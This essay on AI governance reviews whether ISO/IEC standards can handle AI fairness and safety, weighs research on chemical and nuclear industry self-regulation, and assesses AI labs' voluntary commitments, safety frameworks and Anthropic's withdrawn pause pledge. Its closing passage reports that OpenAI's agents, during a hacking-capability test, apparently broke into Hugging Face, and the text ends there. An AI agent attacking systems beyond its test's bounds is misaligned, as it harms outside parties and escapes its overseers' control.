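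Anthropic published all nine versions of its scaling policy within 34 months, less time than ISO/IEC allow for one standard to reach its final vote.

### What fairness standards reveal

Roberts and Ziosi wanted to know whether standards bodies can handle AI at all. They conducted 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, whom they chose for their varied positions. Some wrote standards at established bodies, some worked for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and others used standards in government or business. This variety helped because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

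The researchers also had little choice but to interview insiders, because no public datasets show which firms adopt which standards, and many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a text. The interviews are good evidence of what people in the field see as the difficulties, but they can't show how often each difficulty occurs.

To keep the discussion concrete, Roberts and Ziosi focused on fairness in LLMs. Researchers know a fair amount about bias in systems built for one task, such as sorting job applications. They can rebalance the training data, adjust the training method or correct the outputs. Bias in an LLM is harder to address because the model produces text instead of a yes or no, companies use the same model for many purposes, and developers update it often. Any bias in the model can also carry over into products other companies build on it.

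The interviewees respected the established bodies' reputation, procedures and record. They agreed that international standards could help make LLMs fairer, but identified four obstacles.

Companies often lack a reason to adopt the standards. Interviewees said that some firms had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, but that these firms were exceptions. Industry consortia and government institutes publish overlapping guidance, often in closer cooperation with the labs, and several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options. Regulation or certification could give companies a reason to choose an ISO standard, though a certificate for an LLM might lose its value soon after the developer changed the model.

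Fairness also involves moral and political choices that technical committees are not used to making. American regulators use a four-fifths rule as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer that hires 50% of its male applicants, for example, fails the test if it hires fewer than 40% of its female applicants. According to one interviewee, a system that followed this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain because the equality laws there are different. Committees can avoid such conflicts by writing in more general terms, but this leaves out much of what people disagree about. One ISO/IEC report, for instance, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

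A third difficulty is that participating takes so much time and money that civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries are under-represented. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. By then, some of the standards they joined to influence could be nearly finished.

Finally, the interviewees thought the procedures were too slow for current problems and that attempts to include more people had slowed them further. Some new participants could not attend regularly, so others took their place and reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Broad participation therefore partly conflicts with speed. Cihon's original case for standards bodies needs both, because a body that moves too slowly will not reach the newest systems, and excluding people to save time reduces its legitimacy.

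Dangerous-capability testing raises less moral disagreement than fairness, because few delegates would argue that models should help people make biological weapons. Countries could still disagree about how much risk to tolerate. But Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature area of AI policy. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities are newer and less settled, and much of the evidence is inside the labs. According to the interviewees, some of those labs, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. The slow process would therefore probably be a bigger obstacle for a safety standard than for a fairness standard.

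### Trailing-edge rules and leading-edge tests

Roberts and Ziosi conclude from these findings that established standards bodies should write general rules for "trailing-edge" problems, where people already know broadly what good practice is, rather than try to "standardise the frontier". They argue that "leading-edge" matters, such as new ways to test the latest models, should go to faster partners, including industry consortia and government safety institutes.

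Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace ISO and IEC, as roughly happened with the internet, where engineers preferred the Internet Engineering Task Force to ISO. But internet standards were coordination standards. AI safety standards are mostly enforced standards, which need outside pressure, and ISO and IEC already have links to governments and certifiers that can supply some of it. Roberts and Ziosi also rejected simply speeding up the established bodies, because this could weaken the consensus procedures that make their standards valuable and would still leave them slower than their competitors.

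Cihon has accepted much the same limit. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung called for more safety researchers to join standards bodies. Replying to their post, Cihon welcomed the call but said a key limitation of standards was that "it's difficult for them to influence the vanguard". In his account, leading developers usually work out a good practice first, and a standard then spreads it to everyone else. He thought standards for alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend) would have to develop differently, but he did not think the obstacle was insurmountable.

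This considerably narrows his original claim about reach. A standard may cover more companies than any lab's policy can, but the most advanced lab may learn little from it. Such a standard would be useful if the main danger came from careless labs behind the leader, which could learn from its precautions, but much less useful if the danger came from the leader's newest model.

Defenders of standards can reply that a good standard doesn't need to describe the latest tests. A management standard, which sets out how an organisation should run itself, could require a lab to keep a written procedure for choosing capability tests, review the choice before each major release, and have someone independent check that staff followed the procedure. These requirements would not go out of date as models improved, and an auditor could certify the organisation without starting again for every new model.

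This reply is good but incomplete. Management standards age slowly because they leave out the details that age quickly, so two labs could both comply with the procedure above while one ran demanding tests and the other ran tests that almost never found anything wrong. Roberts and Ziosi contrast this with shipping containers, for which a standard on dimensions and performance is all a manufacturer needs. An AI standard also needs a layer of what they call technical specifications, which describe how to carry out a test. For instance, a standard could call for a developer to evaluate its model, and MLCommons could supply the benchmark. Whoever writes these specifications decides much of what the standard means in practice, and may never have sat on an ISO committee.

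If an ISO/IEC document will need frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency to keep it up to date, subject to approval by senior management. SC 42 could in principle write a stable standard on capability testing and have such an agency maintain a list of acceptable tests. The agency could then quickly update how developers should test, without reopening the slower decision about what they must do. However, the agency would need people with access to recent models, and the labs would have to provide that access.

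### Faster routes and less scrutiny

Committees can also save time by publishing something less than a full standard, or by adopting a text written elsewhere. A Technical Specification is for subjects still under development. It can contain requirements, like a full standard, but skips the enquiry vote by all national bodies. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is for urgent needs, and the committee can either write it or adopt an existing outside document.

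Until October 2026, outside organisations could also use a fast-track procedure, or a separate one for turning a publicly available specification into a full international standard. Roberts and Ziosi thought that even these were slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny risked corporate capture, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests. ISO and IEC have now replaced both with a single adoption process. The table compares the current options, counting only the standard periods for comments and votes.

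| Route | Comment and voting periods | Votes in favour needed if 38 participating members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Full standard | 38 weeks | 29 |
| Technical Specification | 20 weeks | 26 |
| PAS based on an outside text | 8 weeks | 20 |
| Full standard adopted from an outside text | 16 weeks, or 24 if the organisation first needs approval to submit texts | 29 |

A PAS is the quickest option. If an industry consortium had already written a good testing protocol, the chair of SC 42 could put it to a vote without a separate vote on the proposal, and members could approve it by a simple majority eight weeks later. It would pass with 20 countries for and 18 against, even if all 18 had objected for technical reasons. But it would lack the status of a full standard, and committees may publish competing specifications, so a lab could choose the one that suited it best. After six years at most, the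 committee has to convert a PAS into another type of document or let it lapse. That limit may be an advantage for AI, because an old test can't remain in place just because nobody reviewed it.

The adoption process has stricter checks. Unless a committee or an existing liaison organisation proposes the text, the organisation behind it must first be approved as a Recognized Submitter by a two-thirds vote. Members then have four weeks to vote on whether to consider the text and 12 weeks to vote on the text itself, which must pass the same two tests as any other standard. This answers part of Roberts and Ziosi's concern, because a company or consortium could not get its document adopted with a bare majority.

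But members have little power to improve what they receive. If their comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, it goes through the ordinary process if the submitter has agreed to that, and otherwise the adoption ends. Other objections can wait until a future revision. Suppose the consortium's protocol was sound on biological weapons but let developers choose their own outside reviewers. A delegation that disliked the clause on reviewers could vote against the whole document or accept it as it was, and some would probably accept it to get the rules on biological weapons. In the ordinary process, delegations could have argued over that clause in the working group and commented on it in the committee draft.

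The quick routes also count only the time after someone has written the text. The committee saves time because a smaller group has already done the drafting elsewhere, without having to include every country or respond to every comment. That group might consist of independent safety experts, or it might consist of the labs that the standard is supposed to restrain. The procedure works the same way for both, so it matters a great deal who has the money and staff to write a usable draft first. (The US standards agency, NIST, has been trying to widen this early stage with preliminary drafts that outsiders can comment on.)

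O'Keefe and colleagues suspected that existing standards bodies would not deal adequately with the safety of very advanced AI, and suggested investigating a new body focused on it. This body would start and update standards very quickly and publish them free in several languages. It would also state how much each standard, if properly applied, would reduce the worst risks, so that nobody mistook compliance for safety. Its standards would cover organisations as well as individual systems, and would forbid a lab to conclude that a model was safe just because it had met a list of technical requirements. Cihon agreed in his reply that a dedicated body could make sense.

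A new body would be freer to set its own pace, but it would still need other people to accept its rules. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to have ANSI accreditation for credibility. They recognised that the usual safeguards, such as balanced representation and a right of appeal, could cause delay, but hoped that a body with a narrower purpose could apply them faster. They still expected that reforming the existing organisations or building a new one would take several years.

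## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

AI companies have been writing their own safety rules for only a few years, but other industries have done so for decades. The closest match to the choice between lab self-regulation and open standards comes from American factories, which could join either of two environmental management schemes. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme. ISO 14001, Cihon's main example of a costly standard that spread, is an international standard with outside auditors.

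Researchers can use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, to check what both schemes achieved. Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, and those reports go into the database. Companies do their own reporting, so the figures aren't perfect, but they cover both members and non-members.

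### A programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by creating a code called Responsible Care and requiring every member to adopt it. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that they appear in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

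Responsible Care's six codes contained over 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. AI labs that tried to punish one another could face the same limits.

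Some scholars expected the programme to fail because companies could benefit from the better reputation without doing the work. Others thought that embarrassment in front of peers, new values and shared techniques would change behaviour even without penalties. King and Lenox tested these predictions using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A large plant in a dirty branch could therefore score well if it polluted less than similar plants.

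Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2 points, which King and Lenox treat as no real change. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry still fell by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

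King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, to allow for lasting differences between firms. The estimated harm from membership was then no longer statistically significant. But this test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

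### Why poor performers joined

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the companies it was meant to exclude. Suppose membership costs $100,000 a year and saves a company $5 million after an accident, because the company can tell courts and customers that it followed accepted practice. A careless company with a 10% chance of an accident each year expects to save $500,000 by joining. A careful company with a 1% chance expects to save $50,000, less than the fee. Only the careless company joins, so anyone who takes membership as a sign of care will be wrong.

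King and Lenox found some evidence of this. Companies that polluted more than others in the same branch were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, and they had an honest reason to, since a scandal anywhere in the industry could damage their reputations. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

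Adverse selection also makes a scheme hard to evaluate, because members may pollute more due to which companies chose to join rather than the scheme itself. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two effects using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying.

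In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. If many plants that became members this way reduced their pollution more than similar non-members, the programme would deserve some credit.

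Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found instead that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

That number deserves some caution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Before they corrected for companies' choice to join, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution. After the correction, the figure was 3% to 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so it could have been due to chance. Most of the apparent harm in the draft therefore came from the kind of company that joined. The method also assumes that Dow's engineers don't apply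 what they learn in New Jersey to their work in Louisiana. Statistical checks gave no reason to reject that assumption, but they cannot prove it.

The draft and the published article differ on whether Responsible Care made pollution worse, but neither gives reason to think it reduced pollution much.

### Fewer accidents and a better reputation

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

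The size of this effect is doubtful. The slide deck *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* uses a statistical model to estimate that members would have 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and 1.3 with it. Non-members had 1.1, so the estimate implies that members' plants would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as everyone else's. The result also only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be worthwhile.

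Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for accidents and pollution to the costs and savings of preventing each. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and a company can prevent some accidents if its senior managers pay more attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign safety reports, and those from leading firms pressured laggards at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may bring no profit, especially if the pollutant is unregulated. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately, but it fits the earlier distinction between rules that firms want to follow and rules that need outside pressure.

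The programme also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm an accident at one chemical company did to others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. This benefit did not depend on lower emissions. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas a trade association whose members share only a reputation can protect them by changing what the public thinks.

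### ISO 14001 and its auditors

ISO 14001 requires an organisation to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, monitor progress and correct failures. An outside auditor checks the management system. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't limit emissions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* notes that, to be certified, a company needs a system designed to work towards legal compliance but doesn't have to comply fully with the law.

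In *Covenants with weak swords*, whose title refers to the standard's limited power to monitor and punish, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classed as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for each facility's past emissions and legal record and correcting for its choice to seek a certificate. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without certification.

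This result is encouraging for standards bodies, but a facility's record doesn't show its managers' latest decisions. If a new manager orders a clean-up and applies for a certificate in the same month, the analysis can wrongly attribute the clean-up to the certificate. The statistical correction is meant to prevent this error but, as with Responsible Care, it depends on assumptions about why facilities join. Every facility in the sample was also under close legal supervision, so the result can't show what a certificate achieves without a regulator.

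Later researchers disagreed about the effect. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that Toffel reached the same conclusion as Potoski and Prakash by a different method. King, Lenox and Terlaak found that certification reflected efforts to improve a management system but was not associated with lower emissions. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) lists several other studies that found no relationship. Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest that heavy polluters may seek certificates to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. ISO 14001 may therefore suffer from adverse selection too.

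The disagreement may partly reflect decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a rule on paper without changing its daily work. A factory could write a plan for using less solvent, train its staff and keep good records for the auditor, but set a target so low that production doesn't change. Boiral (2007) writes that organisations often adopt ISO 14001 because they want outside recognition, and a company with that motive has little reason to go beyond what the auditor will check. Certified facilities in the United States differ greatly in how thoroughly they apply the standard, and these differences affect their environmental results.

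### Responsible Care adds auditors

If outside audits explain why ISO 14001 appears to do better, adding them to Responsible Care should have helped. The American Chemistry Council added them from 2005 and required all members to complete one by the end of 2007. It modelled the certification on ISO 14001, and companies could choose a combined certificate that covered both schemes. This change is the closest thing to a direct test of whether an industry programme improves when it adopts features of an international standard.

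The results were disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed at members' plants after certification with how they changed at other chemical plants. This design removes any fixed difference between the two groups, and they also corrected for companies' choice to join. They found no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar design on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

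Certification might have looked weaker than it was for three reasons. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues counted every member as certified from 2005, although some may not have had an audit until 2007. Government rules also covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so auditors were often checking things that companies already had to do. Finally, some members may already have held ISO 14001 certificates.

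Even so, this record gives little reason to think that auditing a company's procedures reliably changes what the company does. The programme is still running, and according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*, more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and certain emissions fell. But the whole industry was already reducing its emissions in the 1990s, so without a comparison with non-members, a fall in emissions is weak evidence that the programme works.

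| Scheme | Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, self-assessed | King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | No faster improvement in emissions, possibly slower |
| Responsible Care, self-assessed | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Responsible Care, self-assessed | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount |
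| Responsible Care, certified | Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No detectable effect of certification on emissions |
| Responsible Care, certified | Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | No significant effect of certification on accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Potoski and Prakash | Over 3,000 facilities | Larger cuts in emissions |

ISO 14001 did somewhat better, which gives some support to Cihon's preference for standards bodies. But the ISO 14001 studies cover a different group of factories, and their results conflict, so the advantage is too uncertain to justify choosing a standards body for this reason alone.

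### Nuclear power's inspectors

Nuclear power is the best case for self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes how the industry's safety standards, operations and management changed, and considers self-regulation a surprising success.

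Unlike Responsible Care, which asked companies to assess themselves, INPO sent teams to inspect every plant and gave each plant a rating. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the official regulator, says the inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. INPO kept the ratings from the public but showed them to the operators' chief executives at private meetings, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Confidentiality may have made staff more willing to admit problems, but it also left the public unable to check whether INPO was too lenient.

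Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they share the cost of a large accident at any plant, which Devanney says made them "the effective insurers of each other". Chemical companies shared a reputation, but a careless nuclear operator could also cost its competitors money. Leaving INPO was not a realistic option, because a plant outside it would, according to Devanney, find it almost impossible to get insurance.

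INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO rarely had to call on the NRC because every operator knew it could. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, also works under a public regulator.

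It is hard to tell how much INPO itself achieved. Rees drew on well over 100 interviews, which are good evidence of how the inspections worked and why people took them seriously. But almost all operators joined at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, as they did for the chemical industry. Three Mile Island would probably have led operators and the government to take more care even without INPO.

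The case also doesn't show which feature mattered most. Devanney mostly credits shared liability and has little respect for the NRC. King and Lenox emphasise the NRC, and add that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. An operator lost little by sharing a safety improvement with a company that didn't compete for its customers. AI labs are also few, but they compete much harder.

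### Inspections and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when those that committed to regulate themselves followed through. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

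Surveillance made companies more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves, but explicit threats did not. One plausible explanation is that a promise may be enough to make a specific threat go away, whereas regular inspections continue after the promise. More discouragingly, companies with poor records, whose behaviour most needed to change, were the least likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

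McAllister distinguishes three ways a government can support private rules without writing them: adopting private standards in public rules, endorsing an industry's self-regulation, and relying on third parties to verify compliance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. He also recommends impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules. His support for using the threat of regulation is in tension with Short and Toffel's result. Perhaps a general threat keeps a whole industry attentive, while a threat against one company produces a quick promise, but neither study tests this.

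### Conditions to check at AI labs

The evidence most strongly supports the view that effective self-regulation needs consequences and continuing outside scrutiny, which INPO had and the original Responsible Care lacked. The case for shared liability comes mainly from one industry. Studies of certification suggest that auditors should check results as well as procedures, although Potoski and Prakash's findings are a partial exception.

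| Condition | Evidence from other industries | What to look for at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check results as well as procedures | Auditing management systems had no detectable effect on Responsible Care members' emissions or accidents | Evaluators test models and safeguards themselves, and the lab cannot choose which findings they report |
| A breach has a cost | Responsible Care had expelled nobody by 2000, while INPO could turn to the NRC | Someone outside the lab can impose a penalty that the lab cannot waive |
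| A public regulator keeps watching | Facilities under close surveillance were more likely to follow through | Officials have the legal power and technical staff to inspect the lab |
| Poor performers cannot use membership as cover | Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care | The scheme has entry requirements and has refused or expelled a company |
| Companies pay for each other's failures | Nuclear operators shared accident costs and needed INPO membership for insurance | Labs share liability, or insurers demand independent inspections |
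| The precaution is cheap or profitable for the company | Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution | The lab would lose little revenue or time by taking the precaution |

A lab could meet the last condition for some risks and not for others. For example, it has a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its model, but much less reason to delay a profitable release because of a danger to people who aren't its customers. Protecting its models well would therefore be only weak evidence that a lab would accept a delay.

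The comparison with chemicals is weakest on measurement. King and Lenox could test companies' claims because the law already required factories to report each chemical by weight. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". In AI, most of the risks that concern safety experts have no comparable unit of measurement. A test may miss a dangerous capability, and there is no agreed way to add up the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

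Counting accidents would not solve this problem. The chemical plants had 304 serious accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or about 1.3 per 100 plants a year. At that rate, five AI labs would have one serious accident between them about every 16 years, far too few to tell a careful lab from a lucky one. For the worst AI risks, a single accident could be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent. Outsiders would have to judge a lab on evidence from before any accident, including its failed tests and near misses, and the lab holds most of that evidence.

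## Do labs keep their own rules, and do those rules bind anyone else?

Researchers checking whether AI labs keep their promises have to start with what the labs choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this published material to examine the White House commitments of 2023. It covers 16 companies, the original seven and nine more that had joined by July 2024.

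The White House text doesn't specify what a company would have to do to keep each promise, so Wang and colleagues broke its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the text's own words, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored whether each company had shown that it met each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Each researcher gave 480 scores. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording.

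The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company may protect its model weights well without telling anyone how. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights, the worst result for any commitment. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be closer, since only five companies scored above zero and none got full marks, which caps the average at 20.8%.) Companies have less excuse for silence about rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders don't know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

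Some high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many passed automatically because they didn't make models of that kind.

In Wang and colleagues' study of AI companies' commitments, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other companies scored 41%. In the chemical industry, by contrast, heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. The Forum's entry requirements may explain some of the difference in scores, but so may the scoring method, which favors companies that publish a lot. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

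### Twenty signatures in Seoul

One Seoul promise that anyone could check was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The number of signatories later grew from 16 to 20. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that did not keep the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

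Publishing a document was the easiest part of the bargain, and 40% of the signatories didn't manage it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other 12 labs' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores rate what each framework says, not whether the lab follows it. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also largely developed the benchmark, and people who think nuclear power is a poor model for AI will give the results less weight.

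All 12 companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most described important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often didn't make clear who had the final say.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Labs had already published many of these practices, but most of their rivals hadn't copied them. This bears on Amodei's hope that good practices will spread from lab to lab without enforcement.

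Vague wording would also make an outside auditor's job harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how a reviewer could check whether a lab follows its framework. The reviewer could grade each commitment as written, but the grade would depend heavily on interpretation. Alternatively, someone could first turn the commitments into controls, meaning specific steps a reviewer can look for. For example, a promise to "limit access to model weights" might become a list of approved staff and a monthly check of the access logs. Existing risk management standards could help with this. But the lab, or a firm it pays, would usually design the controls, so the lab would again be writing the rules that the reviewer applies to it.

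### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

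Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ on preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so it has an interest in finding that voluntary rules don't work. Two of the indicators come close to rewarding agreement with the institute: whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. But they are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about 3% of the overall grade. The institute's choice of experts probably matters more, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential.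 Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach to developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also rank near the top in the White House study, whose researchers had no connection with the index. That agreement is some reason to trust the ranking. But both assessments depend mainly on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor safety. Both could therefore overrate the safety of labs that disclose the most.

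### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's is the best documented case. Under its old policy, GovAI explains, Anthropic set safeguards to keep the risk acceptable at each capability level and committed to pausing if it couldn't provide them. It removed that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would now not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

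Anthropic explained that it had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws, but only part of that had happened. It added that a lab that paused might fall behind, because AI was developing quickly and American politicians hadn't agreed on federal rules. The cautious lab in the earlier example, whose rival cuts corners, is in the same position.

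*responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's revision of its policy, argues that the company had always been free to revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both points seem right. Anthropic followed the letter of a policy that allowed amendments, but people who had treated the policy as a fixed commitment lost something.

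The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models that are too risky has a similar loophole. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets a company's approach "evolve" as long as the company tells the public and explains why, and Anthropic did both.

An unconditional pledge to pause is worth most when pausing would hand business to a rival. Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it had come to expect that situation. The main weakness of a rule that its author can change is that the pressure that makes the rule necessary is also a reason to amend it. In a second post on the new version, thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says its value rests on trust in Anthropic.

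Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. Promises that refer to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues found in several frameworks, can cause this kind of erosion. Suppose three labs rate 8, 6 and 3 on some scale of caution, and each promises only to be as careful as its least careful capable rival. The first two may then drop to 3, and their promises won't require them to do better until the third lab improves. Anthropic's current policy is stricter, since the company promises to delay if it is clearly well ahead.

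### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework also failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's August report, the attack took place on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

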